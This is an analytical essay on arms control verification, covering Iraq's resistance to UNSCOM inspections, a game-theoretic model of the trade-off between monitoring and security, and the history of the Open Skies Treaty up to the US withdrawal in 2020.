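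Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer blames too much of this on Iraqi mismanagement, because Iraq also needed to believe it would get something for telling the truth. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that the UN should lift sanctions if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. Ekéus later said that UNSCOM's biggest problem had been persuading Iraq to cooperate when lifting sanctions would have been too politically damaging for American leaders. Saddam told his advisers more than once that he could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

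### What the Iraqi records support

The meetings Saddam recorded while in power seem more useful as evidence of Iraqi thinking than the FBI's interviews with him in 2004. The speakers at those meetings had reason to flatter Saddam, but they were not trying to persuade American interrogators or avoid a prosecution. The National Security Archive (2012), a research organisation in Washington, suggested instead that the FBI interviews are probably the best evidence available.

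In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans "the missiles, and the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons" and got nothing in return. In 1998 he told colleagues who might still suspect Iraq had weapons, "We have nothing; not even one screw." These remarks are strong evidence that he believed Iraq had disarmed. He could still have told his advisers the truth while bluffing Iran, but Pauly does not report him proposing this in the recordings.

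The other two explanations are compatible and largely apply to different years. Fear of admitting past violations accounts well for the incomplete declarations of 1991 to 1995. Protecting Saddam's guards accounts better for the blocked searches of 1996 to 1998, when Iraq had already disclosed most of its weapons secrets. The two motives could also operate together, because Iraq could not explain how it had hidden its programmes without admitting that it had lied and identifying the people who did the hiding, many of whom also protected Saddam.

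Throughout, Saddam expected sanctions to continue, so he had little reason to accept either risk. If he also thought some uncertainty might worry Iran, he may have been less eager to clear it up, but there is no sign in the records that this was his main reason.

### How obstruction became proof of hidden weapons

American officials mostly treated Iraq's resistance as evidence that it still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that some intelligence analysts pointed to Saddam's fear for his safety as another possible motive, but senior officials paid little attention. In 1997, 1999 and 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had almost no direct evidence, but this did not surprise them because Iraq was known to be good at hiding things.

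A blocked search is good evidence of hidden weapons only if a state with weapons is much more likely to block it than a state without them. Saddam had a strong reason to keep foreigners out of his palaces whether or not he was hiding weapons. A refusal to open a missile factory, where his guards had no other secrets to protect, should have worried the inspectors more than a refusal to open a palace.

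The 1995 disclosures made it harder for later inspectors to persuade Washington of anything. Vice President Dick Cheney said Kamel's case showed that defectors often revealed more than inspections did. In December 2002, while UNMOVIC was searching Iraq, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made much the same point. On that view, an inspection that found nothing was weak evidence that Iraq had no banned weapons. If a blocked inspection also counted against Iraq, it had almost no way to reassure Washington.

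In January 2006 the CIA completed a secret review of its own mistakes, which the National Security Archive obtained six years later. In it, the agency faulted its analysts for failing to look at events "through an Iraqi prism". *CIA Declassifies ‘Oops’ Review on Iraq WMDs* (2012) quotes the agency's admission that they had thought too little about what "a paranoid dictatorship" would most want to protect. The agency also conceded that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was true. As TIME summed up the agency's excuse, Saddam used to lie about his weapons, so the CIA believed he was still lying. Analysts had good reason to be suspicious in 1995, but they did not consider enough whether Iraq had changed.

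Saddam made a related mistake. According to The Vindicator's news report *The CIA misread Saddam*, he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If so, he may have assumed that Washington knew he had disarmed and that its questions were a pretext. Pauly reports that after the invasion, captured Iraqi scientists were surprised when a former American inspector came to ask about old discrepancies in their weapons accounts, because they had thought the inspectors never really cared about the answers.

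### When no level of monitoring will work

Coe and Vaynman built a formal model of the problem that Saddam's palaces presented. One state can arm in secret, and a rival can respond with sanctions, a military build-up or war. Both would be better off with a deal in which the first state does not arm and the rival offers it better terms. For the deal to last, the rival must have a good enough chance of detecting cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The deal must also meet a security requirement, which is that the monitoring must not give the rival such a military advantage that it would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal.

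How much monitoring a deal needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If a state could build a decisive weapon quickly, its rival must watch it more closely. Sometimes satellites and spies are enough, and no one needs to let inspectors in. Otherwise, a deal is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than the monitored state can safely allow.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating if nobody notices, and loses 20 if its rival catches it. If the chance of being caught is p, its average gain from cheating is 10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p, or 10 − 30p, which falls to zero when p reaches one in three. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 6 to the state if it complies, before counting any harm from monitoring, and that closer monitoring exposes more of its secrets.

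| Chance of catching a cheat | Average gain from cheating | Security cost of monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| One in three | 0 | 9 | −3 |
| One in two | −5 | 14 | −8 |

The state would accept monitoring that catches one cheat in five, but it would then gain by cheating. To remove that gain, the rival needs a one in three chance of catching a cheat. Monitoring at that level reduces the state's security by 9, more than the 6 that the agreement is worth to it, so the state will not sign. More monitoring makes the agreement worse for the state. If a different kind of inspection could catch one cheat in three while reducing the state's security by 4, the agreement would be worth 2 to the state, and both sides could accept it.

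In the illustration, lost security is simply a harm to the inspected state. In the model itself, the problem is that the rival cannot commit to not using what it learns. It might agree to inspections in good faith, discover an easy way to attack, and then find attacking more attractive than keeping its word.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq could not allow enough monitoring to satisfy the United States without endangering Saddam. Before 1991 Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme from American intelligence, and it kept most of its biological programme secret until 1995. It had also kept scientists who could restart the work. The United States therefore could not rely on its own satellites and spies. Coe and Vaynman think that inspectors watching every possible site could have satisfied the United States at far less cost than a war, and they point out that the Iraq Survey Group searched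 the country during an insurgency. But inspections on that scale would have exposed Saddam's guards while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

Some of the same reasoning applies to states hiding weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a shortage one minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how small those stocks were, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

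The trade-off is not fixed, though. In talks with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time in any missile-related facility, but later decided it could not safely accept them itself. From 1985 the two sides worked out a narrower arrangement that allowed access to only one production plant, with a sensor that kept the details of permitted missiles secret. The United States accepted that the Soviet Union might be able to hide some violations, but thought it could catch enough of them.

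### How well the theory fits Iraq

It is very hard to measure how much security a state loses by admitting inspectors. Saddam could not have calculated how much a palace's floor plan would improve the chances of a coup. During the missile talks, Soviet political leaders revised their estimate of the danger when they decided that the armed forces mainly wanted to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe officials thought the problem was by what those officials said in private, which is better evidence than a failed negotiation. But the Soviet case shows that officials can exaggerate the danger even to their own government.

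A state can also cite security when it is really cheating. Until 1995 the Special Security Organization was both protecting Saddam and hiding evidence of banned weapons, so UNSCOM would have been foolish to accept his safety as a reason to stay away. The model does not help much with this problem, because it assumes that the rival knows how much security the other state would lose by opening up, and everything else relevant except whether that state is secretly arming. But in their account of Iraq, Coe and Vaynman write that American officials were largely unaware of how much Saddam feared the inspections.

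The model also assumes that the monitoring side never gets a false alarm, but in 2002 American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had an arsenal of banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number of false alarms would not change their results, but that more would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied. Pauly thinks Saddam expected something very close to that.

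In the model, a state chooses whether to accept inspection, whereas the Security Council had ordered Iraq to accept it. But Iraq could still decide how much access to allow at each site, and in 1998 it risked bombing rather than cooperate fully. The theory can therefore help explain where Iraq stopped cooperating, though it is less useful for judging whether an agreement was available.

Coe and Vaynman claim that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them and there would have been no war. Pauly's evidence makes both claims doubtful. Saddam expected sanctions whether he cooperated or not, and he feared punishment for what he might admit, so he had reasons to hold back even from inspectors who posed no threat to his guards. Bush said publicly in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go, and the United States invaded even though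 Iraq readmitted inspectors that November.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, raises a similar difficulty about arms control in general. He thinks other questions come before the much-discussed one of how rivals can prove compliance without exposing themselves to spies, and he looks to research on why adversaries negotiate at all. In Iraq's case, safer inspections alone would not have produced an American promise to lift sanctions.

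As one remedy, Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who sees everything and tells the rival only whether the state is complying. In principle, this would remove the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust the inspector, and Coe and Vaynman cite UNSCOM as one that a rival reportedly penetrated. The danger of letting UNSCOM into a palace depended on both what its inspectors saw and who would hear about it afterwards. By relying so heavily on American intelligence, UNSCOM gave Saddam more reason to refuse the access it needed.

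## How the Open Skies Treaty limited and shared what aircraft could photograph, 1955–2013

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. According to *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, a popular history article, the two governments would also have exchanged maps of all their military installations. Eisenhower presented the flights as protection against surprise attack and a first step towards wider inspection and disarmament. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called the plan an "espionage plot".

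Khrushchev thought the flights would reveal too much, but the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, objected in public that they would reveal too little. Dunay, in *The Treaty on Open Skies in Force*, quotes a speech of August 1955 in which Bulganin said that both countries were so large that they could hide whatever they liked. He also complained that the plan left out forces based abroad, of which the United States had many.

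Khrushchev's objection had more substance. Dunay cites the arms control writer Allan Krass, who argued that in 1955 the United States had the nuclear weapons to attack Soviet forces but did not know accurately enough where they were. Dunay doubts that any American politician planned such an attack. Still, the photographs that might have reassured Washington would also have helped it choose targets, and the Soviet Union, a closed society, would have revealed much more than it learned.

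American motives were mixed too. UNIDIR cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought Eisenhower feared a surprise attack but also made the offer to discredit Soviet peace proposals. The Office of the Historian's *July 20, 1955* includes an American official's account of a meeting the evening before the speech. By that account, nobody argued against the proposal, and the most serious debate was about how to fit it into Eisenhower's remarks on disarmament.

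Eisenhower also knew he might soon get the pictures without Soviet consent, because he had approved the U-2, the high-altitude aircraft that Washington later lent to UNSCOM. In the spring of 1960 the Soviet Union shot one down near Sverdlovsk. The United States denied that the aircraft existed until the Soviet government produced solid evidence.

### The argument over sensors and data

When President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, both superpowers had reconnaissance satellites, so neither depended on aircraft to watch the other. Most of their allies had no such satellites. Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney, urged Bush to include them, and Bush invited all the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

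Negotiators met in Ottawa in February 1990 and in Budapest two months later. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, NATO at first wanted to allow any kind of imaging sensor and let each alliance decide how to share its own pictures. The Americans did not want Warsaw Pact countries to see what NATO's aircraft had photographed. A country could use such pictures of itself to learn which of its hiding places worked and improve the others. The Soviet Union wanted a short list of permitted sensors so that the West could not exploit its better technology. Everyone agreed to ban intercepting signals.

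The East European governments no longer wanted to depend on Moscow for equipment, and they persuaded NATO that every party should have access to equally good sensors. But Western export controls covered the most advanced sensors, so the parties could have equal equipment only if NATO did not use its best. The treaty therefore allows only sensors that all parties can buy commercially, and it limits how much detail their images may show. Those limits came at least partly from the demand for equality, not only from a judgement about how much a country could safely reveal.

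The same governments also helped widen the sharing of images. After the Warsaw Pact broke up, they had no alliance through which to exchange images, and they particularly wanted images of Russia.

The negotiators also disagreed about whose aircraft to use. Soviet officials remembered the U-2 and insisted on flying foreign observers in a Soviet plane, while most other states wanted to bring their own aircraft. The negotiators eventually gave the host the right to supply the plane, which became known as the taxi option. Dunay thinks the dispute mattered less than the parties thought, since the other side inspects the aircraft before it flies. He is probably right about cameras, which are hard to hide because they need an opening in the aircraft, but UNSCOM's experience suggests that a hidden radio receiver is harder to find.

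The talks stalled in 1990 and resumed in Vienna in September 1991. By then NATO governments had a practical reason to want an agreement. A 1990 treaty limited heavy weapons in Europe, but only west of the Urals, and the Soviet Union had moved 57,300 pieces of equipment east of the mountains, where that treaty's inspectors could not go. Aircraft could look for the equipment in Siberia. Soviet negotiators became much more accommodating after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, and in November they agreed to allow flights over all Soviet territory.

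Governments signed the treaty in March 1992, but it did not take effect for almost ten years. Twenty-two states had ratified it by mid-1995, but it could not enter into force without Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. Ukraine's parliament failed three times to approve it before voting for it in March 2000. Some Ukrainian officials feared espionage, though Dunay thinks that poor organisation and worries about cost did more to delay the vote. Meanwhile, the signatories made nearly 400 test flights under conditions close to those of the treaty. Flights under the treaty itself began on 1 August 2002.

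### One flight from notice to negative

The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), the official text, gives each party two annual quotas. The passive quota is the number of flights it must accept, and the active quota is the number it may make, which cannot exceed its passive quota. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, Russia and Belarus together 42, Germany 12 and Portugal 2. The first distribution allotted other states 28 flights over Russia and Belarus. It allotted only four over the United States, all to Russia and Belarus. No NATO member asked to fly over another.

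Suppose Germany wants to use one of its flights over Russia and bring its own aircraft. It must notify Russia and all the other parties at least 72 hours before it arrives, naming everyone who is coming and identifying the aircraft. Russia will already have seen a list of Germany's possible crew members and had the chance to reject any of them. Russia then has 24 hours to reply, and may choose to supply the plane itself.

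When the German aircraft lands, Russian officials check that its sensors are covered. The crew can remove the covers only from outside the aircraft, so they cannot take pictures on the way in. Russia may then inspect the aircraft and its sensors, and may ask for a short demonstration flight.

At the airfield where the observation flight will start, the Germans hand over a mission plan that gives the route and height. They may fly over any point in Russia, including military bases and airspace that Russia has declared dangerous. But they may not circle a place or pass over it twice, and they must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any country outside the treaty. Russia has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It may object to the weather, the state of an airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, but not to what the Germans want to see. If the two sides have not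 agreed after eight hours, the Germans may go home without the flight counting against their quota.

The flight cannot start until 24 hours after the Germans submit the plan. Russia therefore has at least four days' warning that an aircraft is coming and one day's warning of its route. This prevents Germany from taking Russia by surprise, but it also gives Russia time to hide things. Woolf (2021), in *The Open Skies Treaty*, a briefing for the US Congress, points out that a host can use the notice to suspend sensitive exercises. UNSCOM's inspectors were looking for hidden weapons, so they kept their destinations secret to deny Iraq such warning. Open Skies flights were better suited to watching large forces, which an army cannot easily move or cover in a few days.

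Two Russian monitors and an interpreter fly with the Germans, plus one more monitor for each station where the crew operates a sensor. Smaller aircraft on short flights carry fewer monitors. If the plane drops below a camera's minimum permitted height, for example because of bad weather, Russia may forbid the crew to use that camera. The crew may not transmit images during the flight. They also may not collect or record radio signals, except those they need to fly the plane and operate the permitted sensors. The aircraft may not carry equipment for collecting or recording other signals, a rule that would have banned antennas like those US intelligence reportedly hid in UNSCOM's relay stations.

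After landing, the crew seals the film in containers while officials from both countries watch. If Germany develops the film at home, it must finish within ten days of leaving Russia and let two Russian officials observe every step. Germany keeps the original negative and Russia receives a copy made directly from it. If identical cameras produce two original negatives, Russia picks the one it wants, so Germany gains nothing by making one worse. Within a week of leaving, Germany sends all the treaty's parties a report on where the aircraft flew and when each sensor was on.

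Any other party may then ask Germany for copies, for a fee, and must tell Russia that it has done so. Russia therefore knows what the cameras recorded and who has asked for it. The treaty does not require parties to share their interpretations, so Russia does not learn what German analysts conclude from the pictures. A government with good satellites and experienced analysts can learn more from the same photograph than one without them.

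### How the parties enforced the limits on detail

Ground resolution is the smallest distance between two objects on the ground at which an image shows them as separate, so a smaller figure means a sharper image. The table gives the treaty's limits and UNIDIR's account of what each kind of image was useful for.

| Sensor | Sharpest resolution permitted | What the images can show |
|---|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 cm | Land vehicles and military buildings, well enough to tell their general type |
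| Video cameras | 30 cm | Similar detail, with a live display on board |
| Infrared scanners | 50 cm | Heat, by day or night, which can reveal whether vehicles or factories are running |
| Radar | 3 m | Large objects such as buildings, airports and ships, through cloud or darkness |

The radar figure is a technical measurement; in practice, the radar can separate two small reflectors only if they are at least five metres apart. The parties barred infrared scanners until 2006 unless the two states involved in a flight agreed to use them.

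Before a type of aircraft could make observation flights, other parties had the right to examine it in a procedure called certification. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament's *Open Skies Treaty* reproduces the annex containing the rules. Up to 40 visitors, normally no more than four from any one country, could spend three eight-hour periods examining the aircraft on the ground. They had access to all of it, and the owner had to remove panels where necessary to show them the sensors and related equipment. The owner also listed everything the visitors brought on board and could check that they had taken it all off, which made it harder for them to leave a device behind.

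The aircraft then flew over a test pattern on the ground, made up of groups of black and white bars of different widths. The examiners found the narrowest bars that a camera could still separate, which gave them its resolution at a known height. From that they worked out the lowest height at which a crew could use the camera.

Suppose a camera resolves 15 cm from 1,000 m, and this figure increases in proportion to its height. The camera reaches the treaty's 30 cm limit at 2,000 m, so the aircraft may not use it below that height. From 1,500 m it would resolve 22.5 cm, which is sharper than the treaty allows, while from 3,000 m it would resolve 45 cm, which is lawful but less useful.

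Under this rule, a camera that resolves 30 cm from 1,000 m may be used at that height, and its pictures are as detailed as those a camera twice as good takes from 2,000 m. The better camera covers a wider strip of ground if both lenses have the same angle of view, but only the poorer one can legally be used beneath a layer of cloud at 1,500 m. States therefore had limited reason to bring their best cameras, which made it easier for countries with modest equipment to take part.

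Haze, contrast and the type of film also affect what a camera can resolve, so the simple formula is only approximate. The owner had to provide separate test results for each type of film. The treaty left the exact method of calculation to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, the parties' standing committee in Vienna.

If the states certifying an aircraft could not agree on the report, the aircraft could not make observation flights until they resolved the matter. This protected host countries against cameras that exceeded the treaty's limits, but it also let a single government ground another's aircraft. This happened to Russia in 2018, when it sought approval for new digital cameras.

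### What a lawful photograph could still be used for

Under the treaty, the data "shall be used exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". No article defines those purposes, but the preamble mentions openness about military activities, checking compliance with arms control agreements, preventing conflicts and managing crises. It also suggests that the parties might later extend the flights to protecting the environment.

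Choosing bombing targets is not among these purposes, but a government that lawfully photographs its neighbour's tank depots to judge whether an attack is coming could use the same pictures to choose targets in a war, as in Vaynman's example of military bases. Dunay writes that the negotiators set the resolution limits so that the sensors could not serve military espionage. The limits do prevent close technical study, such as examining the electronics on a vehicle, but a picture sharp enough to recognise a vehicle is more than sharp enough to locate a barracks.

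The host's right to a copy gives it some protection, because it can see what the flight revealed and move whatever can be moved. It can do little about an airfield or a railway bridge. The 1955 objection therefore still applied to the 1992 treaty, but it mattered less between Washington and Moscow because by then each could find the other's bases by satellite. If a country's neighbours had no satellites, the flights might show them more that they didn't already know.

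The parties also had little means of enforcing the limit on what the images could be used for. The treaty does not provide for inspections of the offices where governments keep and study the images. A state that suspected misuse could complain to the Consultative Commission, but the commission can make a decision only if no party objects, so the accused state could block a finding against it.

The rules on sensors were much stronger because the host could check compliance on its own territory, but they were also incomplete. The Senate committee noted that the treaty did not say what should happen if a host believed, after a flight, that the visitors had misused a sensor. The host controlled the airfield and could hold the aircraft by force, but it had no established procedure for keeping the film in the country. The committee expected that such a dispute could become at least a minor diplomatic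 incident.

### How much the flights were used and who gained from them

Spitzer, in *News from Open Skies*, counts 430 flights between 2002 and 2007, about 80 a year. Woolf puts the total at 1,500 by October 2019, an average of nearly 90 a year. States therefore used the treaty fairly steadily but never filled their quotas, under which Russia, Belarus and the United States alone could be required to accept up to 84 flights a year. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States.

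Governments used some of the pictures to help monitor other arms control agreements. The flights were especially useful for this in Siberia and North America, where inspectors had no access under the agreements on conventional forces in Europe.

The chief American negotiator told the Senate committee that the United States expected to gain less information from the treaty than the many parties without satellites, which could take their own pictures or buy copies of other countries' pictures. Davis similarly writes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the flights gave small and medium-sized European states an independent source of intelligence. Without the flights, such a state might have had to rely on what a larger ally chose to show it, as UNSCOM relied on Washington. A state without a suitable aircraft could borrow one or join another country's flight.

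When the flights began, commercial satellites were a poor substitute for them. UNIDIR reported in 2004 that the best had a resolution of 60 cm and that none provided heat images even at 10 m. By 2018 the most advanced commercial satellites matched the 30 cm resolution of the treaty's cameras, according to the Berlin research group BITS (2018). An aircraft could still fly below the clouds and, unlike a satellite bound to its orbit, take a route that suited the observer.

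Dunay, writing soon after the treaty entered into force, was less impressed. He thought it might already have lost its importance for European security, though it remained somewhat useful for verification and building confidence. His view was reasonable when relations with Russia were fairly good and few people expected a large war in Europe. It looked less convincing in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine.

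In 2014 Ukraine invited other parties to fly over its territory. The treaty allows such extra flights if the host agrees, and they do not count against anyone's quota. According to the Senate committee, the drafters wanted a way to show a worried state quickly whether a neighbour was massing forces to attack. Woolf writes that the flights over Ukraine helped to monitor activity along its border with Russia, but does not say how many there were or what they photographed. Ordinary flights over Russia also continued that year, including a Polish one over the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

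For Ukraine, the invitation had an advantage over asking an ally for satellite pictures, because several governments could take part and judge the images themselves. The risk was that Russia, still a party to the treaty, could also have asked for the photographs of Ukrainian territory under the ordinary rule on copies.

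## The dispute over Russian flights and the US withdrawal, 2014–2020

After the Polish flight over Kaliningrad in 2014, Russia complained that the aircraft had crossed back and forth over the exclave, disrupting its only international airport at serious cost. It then limited later observation flights over Kaliningrad to 500 km. In 2020 the United States cited that limit as one reason for leaving the treaty. It also accused Russia of using photographs from its flights over America and Europe to choose missile targets.

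These complaints need different evidence, though people often treat them as one. A host that prohibits a flight must give all the other parties a written explanation, which can then be disputed, but there is no such record of what a defence ministry does with its photographs.

### Flights that Russia limited or refused

Kaliningrad lies between Poland and Lithuania, and Russia keeps large forces there. Observers could reach it from Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow from which the treaty allowed flights of up to 5,500 km. The Heritage Foundation (2020) pointed out that crews could still fly over any point in Kaliningrad under Russia's limit. The limit restricted how much of the exclave they could cover in one mission.

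The U.S. State Department (2019) argued that Russia's 500 km limit on flights over Kaliningrad broke a decision of the Open Skies Consultative Commission that forbids parties to reduce the maximum flight distance from an airfield. An earlier State Department report, reposted by the blog Vessel of Interest (2016), cited another part of the decision, which forbids a host to increase the number of flights observers need to see all its territory. American experts had concluded that a single 500 km flight was too short to see all of Kaliningrad. Most of the treaty's parties shared the American concern.

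Russia maintained that the limit complied with the treaty. Its foreign ministry claimed that Western observers could still capture between 77 and 98 per cent of Kaliningrad in one flight, according to *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020). This fairly answers anyone who thought Russia had closed the exclave, but it partly concedes the legal point, because even a crew that captured 98 per cent would need another flight to see the rest.

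In 2017 Russia rejected three American flight plans that exceeded the limit, and the Americans shortened them under protest. In February 2020 Russia let the United States, Estonia and Lithuania fly 505 km over Kaliningrad, 5 km more than the limit. James Gilmore, an American ambassador, called the flight "very cooperative". Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, thought it proved only that Russia regarded its obligations as optional. Davis suggests that Russia may have timed the concession to influence the American debate about leaving. The flight did not settle the dispute, but it does suggest that Russia was willing to bargain.

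The dispute over Georgia was older. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised two Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. The treaty barred flights within 10 km of a border with a state outside it, so from May 2010 Russia closed a 10 km strip on its own side of its borders with the two regions. This followed from the treaty if the regions were states, but every other party regarded them as part of Georgia, which was a party to the treaty. Accepting the closed strip would have implied that Georgia had lost them.

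Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing Russian flights. In April 2018 Russia offered to reopen the strip permanently if Georgia let Russian aircraft in again, but when observers tried to use the strip a year later, the policy had not changed. Russia was right that Georgia was not accepting its flights, but its offer would have made every other country's access to Russian territory depend on what Georgia did.

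Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and then designated an airfield there as a refuelling stop for observation aircraft. A Western crew that landed there might have seemed to recognise Crimea as Russian (Lavikainen, 2020, *Open Skies Treaty Became a Victim of the Great Power Competition*).

Diplomacy did solve some disputes. Russia had once restricted flights over Chechnya, and in 2020 four Democratic senators cited the end of those restrictions as a reason to keep negotiating. Russia had also turned flights away when senior officials were travelling. Code and Dagger's *How the US Says Russia Is Cheating in the 'Open Skies'* explains that the State Department objected because Russia could foresee and control its own officials' movements. The US government's official analysis of the treaty, available from the Federation of American Scientists, states that the negotiators allowed air traffic controllers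 to divert a flight only for reasons beyond the host's control, so that a host could not use air traffic control as a pretext. Russia stopped refusing flights because of officials' travel in 2017.

### The exercise near Orenburg

In September 2019 an American and Canadian crew wanted to photograph TSENTR, a large Russian military exercise near Orenburg. The refusal they met is the best documented one, because the U.S. State Department described the flight step by step in its June 2020 compliance report.

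Russia refused to allow the second part of the flight after the two sides had agreed on the mission plan. It said its air traffic controllers could not guarantee the crew's safety. A notice to pilots dated 16 September had restricted flights within 150 km of Orenburg airfield. According to the State Department, Russia had not mentioned the notice during planning.

The crew offered to spend less time over the exercise, and Russia refused. The notice allowed aircraft to fly above 27,000 feet (about 8,200 m), so the crew then offered to fly at 37,000 feet. An airliner could lawfully have taken the same path, but Russia refused again, and the crew gave up and left.

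Russia said in its defence that it had offered another time and the Americans had turned it down. The treaty lets a host propose a different time when a plan crosses hazardous airspace, but only before the two sides agree on the plan, and they had already agreed on this one. The time Russia proposed was also after the exercise near Orenburg had ended, so the crew could not have photographed the troops it had come to see.

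This restriction seems the hardest of the three to defend. The detailed account is American, but Russia, in Davis's summary, disputes the reasons for the refusal more than the events. According to Good Morning America, Ford told reporters that Russia let others look at anything "except for the things we don't wish you to see". That was a fair description of the Orenburg case, but it fits Kaliningrad less well, because crews could still photograph most of the territory there.

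### Retaliation and a year without flights

The United States formally declared Russia in violation of the treaty in June 2017 and announced its own restrictions that September. It limited flights to Hawaii's outer islands to 900 km, stopped waiving certain American flight safety rules for Russian crews, and ended overnight stays at some refuelling airfields. It said these measures were reversible and complied with the treaty. Russia replied in October by ending several arrangements that had made American flights easier, including overnight stays at three airfields. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that the new limits on airbases would begin on 1 January 2018.

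Accounts of the American measures differ. Reif and Bugos date them to 2016 and include restrictions on photographing missile defences at Fort Greely in Alaska that the State Department does not list. Russia complained that it could observe only 2.7 per cent of Alaska while Western crews saw most of Kaliningrad. The comparison is misleading because Alaska is more than a hundred times larger. If Russia's figure is right, it could still photograph an area about three times the size of Kaliningrad.

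In 2018 a dispute over a strip of land 10 km wide stopped regular flights for all 34 parties. The parties had to agree unanimously each year on who would fly over whom, and BITS reports that Georgia rejected any plan that included a Russian flight over its territory. They did not reach agreement until 22 October, when they settled the quotas for 2019. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* quotes an American official who said that Washington could "live without that data", but that its absence hurt the countries with no alternative.

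### Russia's digital cameras

The 1992 treaty specified black-and-white film for still cameras but allowed the Consultative Commission to agree on other recording methods. Russia fitted digital equipment to an older airliner, the Tu-154, and then built two Tu-214ON aircraft for Open Skies flights. The United States was still using film in two aircraft built in the early 1960s.

In September 2018 the United States refused to certify a new Russian aircraft with a digital camera but reversed its decision several days later, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*. Woolf's briefing *The Open Skies Treaty* says this refusal delayed the flights planned for that year. The refusal cannot have been the main cause of the delay, because the parties had already gone more than eight months without agreed quotas.

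The new cameras had to meet the same 30 cm limit on ground resolution as the old ones. But that limit does not restrict how many pictures a crew takes, how well the camera records faint differences in brightness, or what analysts do with the pictures.

Digital cameras help with all of these. They generally record more detail in shadows and bright areas, and analysts can copy the files without loss. Software can line up pictures from different flights and mark what has changed. It can also calculate a building's height from overlapping pictures taken from slightly different positions. Analysts can do much of this with film too, but they have to develop and scan it first.

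Processing can also locate an object more precisely. Suppose a single picture locates the corner of a building to within about 3 m (an invented figure), and the errors in different pictures are random and independent. Averaging nine pictures reduces the typical error to about 1 m, because the error falls with the square root of the number of pictures. Averaging would not remove an error that the aircraft's navigation system repeated in every picture. Someone choosing a missile target needs its position more than a sharp picture of it, and the treaty's limit on resolution does little to restrict how precisely that position can be measured.

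Under some conditions, software can combine overlapping pictures into one sharper than any of them, which could undermine the treaty's limit on image resolution. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Washington Pulls out of Open Skies Treaty, Distressing Allies but Pleasing Moscow* (2020) reports that the Pentagon suspected the Tu-214ON could secretly collect more than the treaty allowed. Examiners can measure a digital camera's output over a test pattern, as they did with film, but this does not show them everything the camera's software might do or store.

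Under the treaty, as published by the Government of Canada, a party that thinks a sensor no longer matches the one it certified can ask for a demonstration flight and, if it is still not satisfied, take the matter to the Consultative Commission. A demonstration flight would reveal a camera that was openly too sharp, but it would be less likely to reveal a second set of files that the crew did not hand over.

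### The charge that Russia was choosing targets

On 21 May 2020 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited the restrictions on flights and accused Russia of using the treaty as "a tool to facilitate military coercion" (Defense One, 2020). He said Moscow "appears to use Open Skies imagery" to support a doctrine of striking critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided conventional weapons.

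The Washington Times (2020) stated the charge as fact at the start of its report, but later quoted Pompeo's more cautious wording. It also described Russian cruise missiles that American officers believed could hit targets such as power grids. The missiles show that Russia could attack infrastructure, but not that it had used Open Skies photographs to find targets.

When reporters asked for details, Ford replied that he was "not at liberty" to explain some of the reasons for the concern. Lavikainen noted in July that the United States had not published its evidence. It may have had good reason, since evidence of how Russian officers chose targets would probably have come from secret sources. But without revealing them, the United States could have used the flight reports that all the parties receive to show its allies whether Russian crews had been following power lines and pipelines. That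 would have made the charge easier to assess, though it would not have proved what Russia did with the pictures.

Earlier American warnings were less specific. According to *The Open Skies Treaty*, some military and intelligence officials thought that better cameras might help Russia make up for weaknesses in its satellites, while others doubted it. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the US Navy's Strategic Systems Programs, told a congressional hearing in 2016 that the flights were "of only incremental value" to Russia beyond its other intelligence. His office was responsible for the navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles, so he had reason to take Russian surveillance seriously. He saw some value to Russia in the flights, but his judgement was much milder than Pompeo's.

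The treaty's wording also seems to forbid such use, although officials and lawyers disagreed. It restricts the data to the treaty's purposes, and the US government's official analysis repeats this restriction. It is difficult to see how planning a missile attack on a power station could serve openness or help to prevent a conflict. Ford, however, called such use "not a violation per se". *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, cites the scholar Justin Key Canfil, who also thought that the treaty did not prohibit it.

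Ford may have meant only that Russia was entitled to take the photographs, which is true. The treaty lets a crew photograph any power station it flies over. If planners later used the picture to prepare an attack, that secondary use would probably violate the treaty as written.

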